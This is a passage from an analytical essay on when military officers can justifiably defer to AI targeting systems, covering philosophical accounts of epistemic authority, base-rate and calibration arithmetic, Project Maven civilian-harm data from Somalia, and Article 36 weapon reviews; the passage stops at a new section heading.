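On the total evidence view, a person treats an authority's verdict as strong evidence but weighs it together with everything else she knows. Supporters of this view often use the example of a doctor who has always given a patient good advice and one day tells him to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's word replaces all the patient's other reasons, he seems to have no way to notice that the advice is mad. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, Worsnip thinks this may be the most forceful of the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objections to pre-emption. He adds that it has less force against deference to a consensus of experts, because it is hard to imagine most of them agreeing on something absurd, and because true science can sound absurd.

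Defenders reply that the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority on this prescription, since he is surer that the pills would harm him than that the doctor is reliable. He should, but he can only do so by comparing the prescription with what he already knew about pills, and pre-emption was supposed to exclude that knowledge from his reasoning.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) calls pre-emption a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that subjects should submit to an absolute sovereign. Jäger stresses that people want to understand things as well as be right about them. Understanding is also useful in a headquarters, where an officer may have to explain to a lawyer why she took the van for a rocket carrier.

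The total evidence view has problems too. People who weigh their own evidence against an expert's word have to assess that evidence themselves, and they tend to be overconfident. As Worsnip sets out the argument, a perfect reasoner could give her own assessment the small weight it deserves, but real people would give it too much, so they may do better to leave it out. Someone incompetent on the subject, like a layperson going through raw climate data, only adds noise by including her own assessment. The same is largely true of an officer looking at radar returns she has no training to read, but probably not of an officer watching a video of a van.

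Another danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the van has a long tube on its roof and the model's score already reflects the tube. If the officer sees the tube and becomes still more confident, she has used it once through the score and once directly. Her interpretation of the tube can still add evidence, as a second radiologist's reading of the same scan can. If she takes the tube for a ladder, her separate judgment is new evidence even though the model has already used the image.

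### Lange on deference to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines, starting from Jäger's definition of authority. The definition is relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal, such as having true beliefs. A source is an authority for a person if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach that goal, and if it can do so because it is in a substantially better position than she is. An "artificial epistemic authority" is an AI system that meets this definition. A system she has been given no reason to trust does not qualify, however good it is, nor does a poor system that she admires.

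Lange thinks that some AI systems could qualify, and he sees why people would want to let their outputs replace human judgment. In narrow domains some of them are more accurate than experts, they do not get tired, and their results are easier to reproduce. But he argues that three familiar objections to pre-emption are worse for AI, largely because its workings are opaque:

- Uncritical deference. An authority may have missed something that the user knows. If its record is good and its workings are hidden, she may assume that it has already taken her reasons into account.
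- Entrenchment. People can get stuck trusting a bad authority. A human expert who is out of his depth may hesitate or contradict himself, but an AI system gives fewer such signs, and it may also shape what its users see.
- Loss of one's own reasons. A doctor who lets an opaque diagnosis replace her reasoning gives up her own grounds and gets no others in return.

The second objection seems overstated for a targeting system. A low confidence score can signal doubt as a person's hesitation does, provided someone has checked that low scores go with more mistakes. A headquarters can also run the same model on thousands of old images and count its errors, which it can't easily do with a colonel. The first objection seems stronger, because the officer with the bread van might well think that a system with access to 179 data feeds must already have the information about the bread.

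Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view, in which an AI output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns it into a rule. The user withholds deference, or reconsiders it, under any of four conditions:

1. Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system. A model tested on vehicles in open desert is now labelling vehicles in a city.
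2. Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The model has mistaken water tankers for fuel trucks three times this week.
3. Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees. A specialist analyst with a similar record says the van is civilian.
4. Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as having bought bread from the van.

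Otherwise, she defers.

This "otherwise" makes the rule hard to distinguish from a moderate form of pre-emption. A defender of pre-emption can say that an authority's verdict replaces the user's own reasons only as long as nothing undermines its authority, and can accept all four conditions as ways of undermining it. On both views, the officer then reconsiders if a condition holds, and if none does, she believes what the system indicates, however doubtful the van looks to her. Lange describes the output as a contribution to her reasons, but when no condition holds, his rule gives her other reasons no weight. A full total evidence view would still let her doubts lower her confidence somewhat.

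The remaining difference is mostly about attention. Lange wants users to stay engaged enough to notice when a condition holds, and he hopes this will also keep their skills from deteriorating. A supporter of moderate pre-emption needs users to notice the same things, but might not expect them to look as hard.

Lange also thinks his account supports human control without appealing to moral values, because someone has to notice the errors and resolve the conflicts. This is a good argument for having a checker, but it doesn't show that the checker must be human. His third condition already lets a second AI system give the warning.

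Few current systems qualify as authorities by Lange's standard. A system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect when one of the four conditions holds. Some medical imaging systems come close. The Australian commander in The Cove's story had a score of 0.94 and ninety seconds. That falls some way short of the standard, which on Lange's account would have been enough to entitle her to distrust the score.

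### Accuracy without expertise

Some philosophers think that even a highly accurate AI system is not an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich, they grant such systems only a weak authority in certain contexts. They think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. In their view, questions about trust and any duty to defer properly concern this hybrid.

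Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and experts against a similar objection. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

The system's lack of expertise matters less than one might expect to what the officer should believe about the van. People rightly trust a thermometer over their own skin, though it has no understanding of heat. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time on vehicles like this one, she should be more confident after a flag, whatever is going on inside the model. But because the system lacks understanding, she can't expect it to notice, as an experienced analyst might, that a question has stopped making sense.

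If people have to trust the officer and the system together, as a hybrid agent, then a headquarters should test them together. A test of the model alone doesn't measure how the officer improves or worsens the final decisions.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for belief, since smoke is evidence of fire even though nobody vouches for it. The claim is more plausible for acting on a machine's recommendation to kill someone, and it is close to Adams's view that an authority must accept responsibility for what it directs.

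### Deferring opinions as deferring decisions

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference in a way that does not require the source to understand anything. Its "experts" include people, a person's current evidence and the objective chances of events. Under this definition, a person defers to an expert if she would rather make any decision using the expert's probabilities than her own, as if granting a power of attorney.

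To make this exact, let π be her own probabilities, and let Eπ be the expected value of something according to them. A decision problem 𝒪 is a finite set of options, and each option O has some utility for her in each way the world might be. A strategy S chooses among the options according to what the expert's probabilities turn out to be. It is "recommended" if it always chooses an option with the highest expected utility by the expert's probabilities. The first principle is then:

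Value: If S is recommended for 𝒪, then for all O ∈ 𝒪: Eπ(S) ≥ Eπ(O).

In other words, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities decide as by picking any option herself. The second principle concerns her estimates:

Total Trust: For any variable X: Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Here X is any uncertain quantity, E(X) is the expert's estimate of it, whatever that turns out to be, and t is any number. If she learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own should be as well. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the estimate is a probability. If an officer totally trusts a system and learns that it gives at least a 90 per cent probability that a van is hostile, she will be at least 90 per cent sure herself.

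Dorst and colleagues prove that the two principles are equivalent. To see why Value implies Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails, so that a person who learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least t still expects X to be less than t. Now suppose she can choose between receiving X and receiving a fixed sum slightly below t. With the right sum, the expert's probabilities favour X exactly when the expert's estimate is at least t, and in those cases she expects X to pay less than the sum. She therefore expects to do better by always taking the sum than by following the expert's probabilities, so Value fails as well.

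An older and stricter principle, Reflection, requires anyone who learns exactly what the expert's probabilities are to adopt them. This leads to contradiction if the expert is "modest", meaning less than certain that her own opinions are the expert ones. The person deferring has learned that these are the expert's opinions and is certain of it, but the expert isn't, so their probabilities can't match. A popular repair removes the contradiction but allows someone to count as deferring to a source that she knows gives 80 per cent to the false answer every time. Value rules this out, because nobody would want such a source to place her bets.

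Value and Total Trust cover every question, but most sources deserve deference on only some. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. In the local versions of the principles, a person values an expert with respect to a question if Value holds for every decision problem whose utilities depend only on the answer to that question. She totally trusts the expert with respect to it if Total Trust holds for every quantity that depends only on the answer. Local Value implies local Total Trust, and Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the reverse is true.

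Local trust can be rational even when a score is slightly off. One of their examples, adapted to a targeting system, has four equally likely cases. In one, the vehicle is hostile and the score is 1. In another, it isn't hostile and the score is 0. In the other two, the score is 0.6, but the vehicle is hostile in only one of them. An officer who knows this should not treat a score of 0.6 as the probability that the vehicle is hostile, since vehicles with that score are hostile half the time. Yet the vehicle is two-thirds likely to be hostile given a score of at least 0.6, and one-third likely given a score of at most 0.6. She totally trusts the system on this question, and would rather have the decision follow its scores than decide without a score.

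She would do better still by reading the score and correcting 0.6 to 0.5. Value compares handing over the decision with choosing based on the opinions she already has, so a system can pass that test even when she could do better by combining its output with what she knows. Parry and Viehoff argued similarly against Haque that doing better than unaided judgment isn't enough.

### One thousand flags

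In the earlier example, the officer is right 70 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. We also assume that each is as accurate with enemy vehicles as with others, and that before anyone looks, a vehicle is equally likely to be either. (If enemy vehicles were rare, more of the flags would be wrong.) The system has flagged 1,000 vehicles as "enemy".

On these assumptions 900 of the flags are genuine and 100 are mistakes. If the officer follows the system alone, she strikes all 1,000 vehicles, and 100 of the strikes are wrong.

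Now suppose she looks at each vehicle herself and strikes only if she agrees. She recognises 630 of the 900 enemy vehicles (70 per cent) and wrongly doubts the other 270. She correctly doubts 70 of the 100 non-enemy vehicles and wrongly accepts 30.

| | Officer agrees: strike | Officer disagrees: hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicle | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Not an enemy vehicle | 30 | 70 | 100 |
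| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

She strikes 660 vehicles and is wrong about 30 of them, so about 95 per cent of her strikes are right. She holds fire on 340, of which 270 are genuine targets.

By the standard of the track-record argument, requiring her agreement is worse than following the system. It gives 700 correct decisions in 1,000 (630 correct strikes and 70 vehicles correctly spared), while following the system gives 900. Since every vehicle on the list is already flagged, requiring her agreement lets the less reliable party decide. However, it also cuts wrong strikes by 70 per cent. Under the track-record argument, every mistake counts equally, but a wrong strike kills people who should have been left alone, while a wrong decision to hold fire lets go a real target that may kill someone later.

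How sure she needs to be before striking depends on how bad each mistake is. If destroying a genuine target counts as +1, holding fire as 0 and a wrong strike as −3, a strike is worthwhile when the probability that the vehicle is an enemy one is above 75 per cent. If a wrong strike counts as −7, the threshold is 87.5 per cent. The system's 90 per cent is above both thresholds. When she disagrees with a flag, however, the probability falls to 270 out of 340, or about 79 per cent, which is above only the lower one.

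The totals give the same result. At the 75 per cent threshold, following the system alone scores 900 − 300 = 600 and requiring agreement scores 630 − 90 = 540, so she should strike despite her doubts. At 87.5 per cent, the system alone scores 900 − 700 = 200 and agreement scores 630 − 210 = 420, so she should hold. The two policies tie when a wrong strike is about 3.9 times as bad as a correct one is good. If it is more than 21 times as bad, she should not strike any of these vehicles without further evidence, even when she and the system agree. Nobody at a headquarters writes down such a ratio, and the law doesn't supply one, but any fixed rule about when to strike implies something about it.

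So the less reliable party's dissent is still evidence, and how much weight it deserves depends on how bad each error would be. Dorst and colleagues' principles give the same answer. Before she looks at a vehicle, the officer can totally trust the system about whether it is an enemy vehicle, because a flag with a 90 per cent probability would make her 90 per cent sure. Once she has looked and doubted, the same flag would make her only 79 per cent sure, and Total Trust fails. She would still let the system decide at the 75 per cent threshold, but not at the 87.5 per cent threshold.

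Lange's rule has trouble with this case. With a record of 70 per cent, the human reviewer is not a comparably reliable authority, and if she is looking at the same images as the model, she has no novel evidence in the ordinary sense. Under the rule, she would defer and accept the 100 wrong strikes. Lange could count the reviewer's independent reading as novel evidence, but then almost every disagreement would be a reason to reconsider, and the rule doesn't provide a way to weigh her view against the system's.

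The overconfidence argument that Worsnip describes also does little to support pre-emption here. Striking only when she and the system agree is about as simple a policy as always following the system, and it doesn't require her to judge exactly how much weight her own opinion deserves. Someone at headquarters can choose between the two policies in advance, once they have decided how bad a wrong strike is.

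All of this depends on her errors being independent of the system's. Worsnip cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that a source which merely reflects another adds no evidence to it. Suppose the officer sees each flag before judging for herself, and then approves 95 per cent of the correct flags and 95 per cent of the incorrect ones. She will approve 950 strikes, of which 95 will be wrong, the same one-in-ten error rate as if she had never looked.

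## What evidence would show that a targeting system is reliable enough

Unlike the officer in the example with 1,000 flags, real officers seldom know how often they or their systems are right. Even those figures would not be enough, because a system that is "right 90 per cent of the time" can still be wrong in most of its flags.

### Better than what, and at what

Showing that a targeting system is reliable requires a comparison, and an unaided officer is too weak a baseline, as Parry and Viehoff's case of Dean and his headphones showed. A fairer trial compares staff using the software with the same staff using the best alternative they could manage.

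One alternative is to wait. Suppose a flag has an 80 per cent chance of being correct and, as before, destroying a genuine target counts as +1 and a wrong strike as −3. Striking now is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Suppose also that another drone could pass over in an hour and establish whether the target is genuine, but that a genuine target would have left by then 40 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and it remains the better choice unless the chance of escape is above 75 per cent. A test that only scores flags as right or wrong cannot show whether waiting is better, because that depends on how often targets leave.

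The test also has to measure the right thing. In 2019, as American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) reports that the survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat's account is true, a detection test would count the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle where the software marked one.

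### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A targeting system's false-positive rate is the share of all civilians that it flags as fighters, and its false-negative rate is the share of all fighters that it misses. An officer who sees a flag needs a different figure, the share of flags that are correct. This is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of fighters in the population.

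A targeting system can classify 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians correctly even when roughly two in three of the people it flags are civilians. In a population of 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters, such a system would flag 45 fighters and 95 civilians. Only 32 per cent of those 140 flags would be correct.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. Let π be the base rate, s the share of fighters that the system flags, and q the share of civilians that it flags. Then:

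Share of flags that are correct = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

With s at 0.9 and q at 0.1, the result moves with the base rate like this:

| Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The officer's 1,000 vehicle flags were 90 per cent correct only because the example assumed that half of all vehicles were enemy ones.

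Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 of the 1,000 people, or 95 per cent, which is better than the system does. For 90 per cent of its flags to be correct while it still caught 45 fighters, the system could flag only 5 civilians instead of 95. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about half of one per cent.

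In other fields, warnings are also less likely to be correct when the thing they predict is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In data where about 17 per cent of defendants reoffended violently, 47 per cent of its warnings were correct. In a group where only 2 per cent reoffended violently, a projected 8 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

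Even trained people tend to overlook how rare the thing they are looking for is. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a mammogram detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Since only 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for this last figure have answered 80 per cent. An officer who hears that a targeting system is "90 per cent accurate" could easily make the same mistake about a man the system flags as a target.

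A system like this can still be useful for searching. A person picked at random from the 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of being a fighter and a flagged person has a 32 per cent chance, so analysts who start with the flags save a lot of time. If they then apply a second check that also classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly, and whose errors are independent of the first, about 40 fighters and 10 civilians remain, so four in five of the remaining flags are correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most in a screening test that leads to a second look, whereas in a decision to detain someone, a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended. False positives matter even more when the decision is whether to kill someone.

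The table also requires a known base rate. In a real district nobody has counted the fighters, and the count would depend on whether it included, say, a man who cooks for a militia. A headquarters can at least calculate the result for a low estimate and a high one. If 32 per cent and 8 per cent are both possible, the officer should know that before she sees a flag.

### What 0.94 does and does not mean

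A score is calibrated if labels with that score are correct as often as it indicates. Establishing this requires checking many labels. If a tester checks 50 labels that scored 0.94 and finds 47 correct, the observed rate is exactly 94 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 98 per cent.

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose testers use equal numbers of fighters and civilians and find that 94 per cent of people who score 0.94 are fighters. If a unit then uses the system in a district where 5 per cent of people are fighters, and nothing else has changed, a score of 0.94 means a probability of about 45 per cent, because fighters are much rarer there than in the test. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a civilian example, in which an instructor's screen shows an essay as "98% AI-generated". If a detector catches 95 per cent of AI essays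 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones, 95 per cent of its flags are correct when half the essays come from AI, but about 16 per cent are correct when one in a hundred does.

A good average can also hide poor performance on one type of target. Suppose a system gives 100 labels a score of 0.94. Ninety of them are on tracked vehicles and all are correct, but only 4 of the 10 on vans are correct. The score looks perfectly calibrated because 94 of the 100 labels are correct, yet the label on the van at the crossroads has only a 40 per cent chance of being right.

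Even a score calibrated for every group doesn't spread the risk of false positives evenly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with two groups whose base rates are 50 and 30 per cent. At any shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false-positive rate. In targeting, an innocent person living among many fighters would be more likely to be flagged than one living among few.

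Finally, the score applies only to a particular label. A 0.94 for "rocket launcher" does not give the probability that the launcher works, that the people around it are fighters, or that the strike would be proportionate. The Cove's story does not specify the label for the Australian commander's 0.94, which could have been accurate for one of these questions without helping to answer the others.

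### Why wars produce poor test data

Laboratory testers can compare a targeting system's answers with the right ones, but in war the right answers are often lost. A strike may destroy the documents, phones and witnesses that would have settled who a man was. When an officer rejects a target the system flagged, usually nobody checks whether she was right. The fighters the system missed don't appear in its records at all, so its false-negative rate is close to unknowable from combat alone.

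The side that carried out a strike usually counts the dead, if anyone does. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, finds that warring parties rarely track the effects of their own actions and do it badly when they try. If a military records every dead man as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, a system that flags men at random will seem to have an excellent record.

Counts of civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia can differ widely. Airwars found 31 incidents since 2007 in which the evidence of civilian harm was at least fair, with 71 to 139 civilians killed, far more than US Africa Command acknowledged, according to The Intercept (2020). New America, a Washington institute, counted 6 to 31 civilian deaths from 219 strikes in Donald Trump's first term alone, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). In April 2025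 the command told New America that its 14 strikes that year had killed about 76 people, all of them "combatants", according to the institute's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025). Later that year the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), a report on a record year of strikes.

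Outside investigators can struggle to establish who was responsible for an attack. After at least 21 people died near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, Airwars found that some sources blamed American aircraft and others blamed ground forces. But their work can still change the official record. In a report that came to light in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, after Airwars had documented that campaign strike by strike. The group recounts this in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

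A military can avoid some of these problems by testing a system on old footage that analysts have already labelled, but the results may not hold in new places. The first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures come from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). They are years old and don't show how well Maven works today.

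### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars published an analysis of what happened in Somalia when Maven arrived. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), follows Manson in dating the arrival to December 2017, at an airbase where American special forces were stationed. The analysis compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to American forces in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny relays the figures; the last row divides deaths by strikes.

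| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. If Maven worked as intended, one would expect more strikes, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up the process.

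A before-and-after comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change, and the article names other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration loosened those rules. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these could have raised the toll per strike without Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not.

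The counts are also uncertain. The two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths, but Common Dreams has reported an Airwars minimum of 92 for all the years since 2007. Revised records or different standards for including incidents might explain the difference.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair conclusion from these data, but they would look much the same if Maven had made each strike somewhat more accurate while the looser rules made strikes in general more dangerous. The data do not show that the software caused the death of anyone who would otherwise have lived. They do undercut any argument that an officer in Somalia should have trusted Maven because of its results there.

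A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, and that the American military was now better prepared to win wars responsibly and precisely. Neither statement included an error rate. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

A military could learn more about a targeting system's reliability by giving it to some units before others, choosing the units at random and keeping the rules for strikes the same for all of them. Investigators who didn't know which strikes had used the system could then establish who had died. Commanders might object to withholding a useful tool from some units, but they could at least record which strikes it had contributed to and let someone outside the unit examine them.

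### What the approving officer must know

Raz would not think it enough for good evidence to exist in a test report the officer has never seen. Under his knowability condition, someone can have authority only if the people subject to it can know that it meets the normal justification thesis and the independence condition. Otherwise, he writes, their belief in its authority is "haphazard". They must be able to find this out through reasonable inquiry, and more inquiry is reasonable when the improvement on offer is more important, so the condition would require a lot of inquiry when lives are at stake.

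Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can meet this condition. Her main criticism is that the normal justification thesis supports the wrong attitude, which philosophers call acceptance, instead of belief. If a person will do better by treating a source as an authority, she has a reason to act as if it were one, but this differs from believing that it is one. An officer might accept the target list because she has nothing better, without believing that the system is sound. A person can also believe something without accepting it. In an example that Placani takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a man believes that a tall ladder is steady but won't act on that belief until he has checked, because so much depends on it.

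Raz could answer that legitimate authority simply consists in being worth following, so the officer need not believe anything further. That seems right, but she still needs a true belief about whether she will do better by following the system. Placani, drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, adds that a false belief may explain or even excuse what someone did, but does not generally justify it.

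Placani also objects that people may be unable to compare the value of getting things right with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz concedes that in such cases it may be undetermined whether someone is under authority. Placani complains that Raz never properly explains the "right reason" that authorities are supposed to help people follow, which makes it hard to check whether they have helped. This last criticism applies to some of a targeting system's judgments more than others. Someone can check whether a sample of vehicles were rocket carriers, but nobody has a set of correct answers for checking whether the expected harm to a clinic was excessive.

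Placani also mentions a tension, much like the one Quigley found, between assessing an authority and letting its directives replace one's own reasons. An armed force can ease this tension by first testing the system on cases where analysts have already reached their own verdicts, and only later having officers rely on it in cases where they can't reach their own.

A true belief about a target doesn't show that a combatant was entitled to hold it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a combatant in a tank who is aiming at a building when her usually reliable data feed shows civilians walking past it. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one to stop her firing, but by coincidence real civilians are walking past at that moment. Her belief is true, and the feed's good record justifies it, but many philosophers would deny that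 she knows civilians are there, because she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt thinks that protecting civilians should not depend on this kind of luck, and that operators need to know that a system is reliable and suits the context.

### The novice's problem

We can't realistically expect an officer to audit a neural network. She could assess the people who vouch for it, but then she faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how someone without expertise can tell which apparent experts to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) lists five kinds of evidence that Alvin Goldman proposed: skill in answering rivals, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track record.

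Levy thinks these are sensible things to look at but that a novice can't use them to build trust from nothing. A well-prepared speaker will out-argue a real expert who debates badly, so a vendor's impressive briefing is mostly evidence of the vendor's skill at presenting. Agreement counts only so far as the experts reached their views independently, and judging that takes expertise in the field. Scientists routinely and properly rely on each other, and an outsider can't easily tell how much reliance is too much. If three contractors report that a model works and all three used the same test images, their reports are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and an officer may have no way of finding out that the images were the same.

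In Levy's view, the criteria let people extend trust they already have to new people and claims. They help someone who starts by trusting good sources but lead someone who starts with bad ones further wrong. This is discouraging for a citizen trying to choose between rival accounts of the climate. An officer is in a somewhat better position because her organisation can arrange whom she has reason to trust and punish those who let her down. Whether her trust is justified then depends mostly on how well the organisation has done this.

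### The chain of trust

Testers, lawyers and the people who buy the system all work between the developer and the officer, and each relies on the others' work. The law requires the legal review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In *UK weapon reviews* (2016), the British government says it conducts these reviews so that commanders and soldiers, among others, "can be assured that UK weapons are lawful".

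Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that states should review targeting decision-support systems, though some may not regard them as subject to review. He counts Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and its Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures, as "means of warfare" because they directly affect the force's ability to attack, even though people make the final decisions. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its reviews might not cover software that only recommends targets. Buchan also cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries carry out such reviews.

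A legal review also doesn't establish that a weapon is accurate. Buchan points out that Article 36 does not require a technical review of how efficient a weapon is, though the lawyers have to understand the test results. Those results can mislead them. If a system distinguished fighters from civilians very well in testing but nobody can explain how, its success may be "more luck than judgement". He thinks technical experts should have to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, and that reviewers should restrict or refuse it if the experts can't. Requiring explainability may be asking too much, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing quite how they work, on the strength of large trials. But drug trials use the sort of patients who will later take the drug, while a targeting system may be used in conditions unlike its tests, against an enemy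 trying to fool it.

The strength of an approval as evidence depends on how often the reviewer would reject a bad system. Suppose that half the systems submitted are good. If the reviewer passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, a system that has passed is about 82 per cent likely to be good. If the reviewer instead passes 85 per cent of the bad ones, the likelihood is only about 51 per cent, and an officer learns almost nothing from the approval. She should therefore worry if a review office has never rejected a system.

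Buchan stresses that a state buying a system must do its own review and can't simply adopt the manufacturer's position or another state's. The Australian commander's model came from a partner, which may well have reviewed it carefully, but Article 36 would still have required Australia to do its own review. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that militaries are fielding decision-support systems without the systems engineering they apply to conventional weapons. Lawyers who review such a system may have no adequate test results to read.

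Then the findings have to reach the person approving the strike. States usually keep their reviews secret. Buchan accepts this as a legitimate security measure, but it leaves people wondering how rigorous the reviews are, or whether they took place. In one of Buchan's examples, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun tells fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, and much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of those conditions without sharing the whole file. For a targeting system, the equivalent might be a page listing what the testers tried it on, how many civilians it wrongly flagged, and which version they used. The Cove suggests a spoken routine in which the operator states the recommendation, its score, the model's identifier and where its data came from, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising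 the strike. This would take only a few seconds, but it would mean little if nobody had told the commander how that model had performed.

### When the model changes

A track record belongs to a particular version of a model, and suppliers update software often. Lawyers disagree about when an update requires a new review. Buchan thinks only a material change does, such as modifying defensive software so that it attacks enemy networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Australia's official guide among others, that review should continue throughout a system's life. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar standard, borrowed from the law on cyber weapons, under which "significant changes" trigger a new review but minor ones that don't affect how the system operates do not. American policy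 requires a review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* argues that an update that alters how a system selects targets can make the system legally new, though the exact threshold is unsettled. This could cover nearly every retraining of a targeting model. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, avoids the dispute by proposing repeated checks, which it calls "Iterative Assessment", as a policy militaries can adopt rather than a binding legal duty.

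Whatever the law requires, evidence about the old version covers the new one only if someone has checked that it still applies. An update can look like an improvement but make things worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 50 of them fighters, an updated model might catch 96 per cent of fighters instead of 90, but clear only 88 per cent of civilians instead of 90. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would rise from 90 to 92 per cent, and the supplier could truthfully report an improvement. In the district, it would catch 3 more fighters and flag 19 more civilians, and the share of flagged people who are fighters would fall from 32 to 30 per cent.

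Retesting should be much more frequent than full legal review, and it can take much less work. A headquarters can run each new version on the same stored cases as the last one, have analysts examine the verdicts that changed, and send the system back to the lawyers if more of the errors now endanger civilians. It also needs some fresh cases, since a supplier that knows the stored ones can tune the model to them. The Cove recommends that Australia publish a trigger for reviewing decision-support systems again once they are in service. It also proposes that units flag any recommendation from a recently updated model. The flag would not stop the strike, but it would change the paperwork and prompt a review afterwards. An officer with ninety seconds to decide would also see from the flag that the performance record she is relying on may belong to a different model.

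## Which questions a targeting system can be trusted to answer

Testers measure a targeting system on particular questions, usually what an object is. A decision to strike also depends on several other questions, some of which have no answer that anyone could check. An officer may therefore have excellent grounds for following the system on one part of the decision and none on another.

### The questions inside a strike decision

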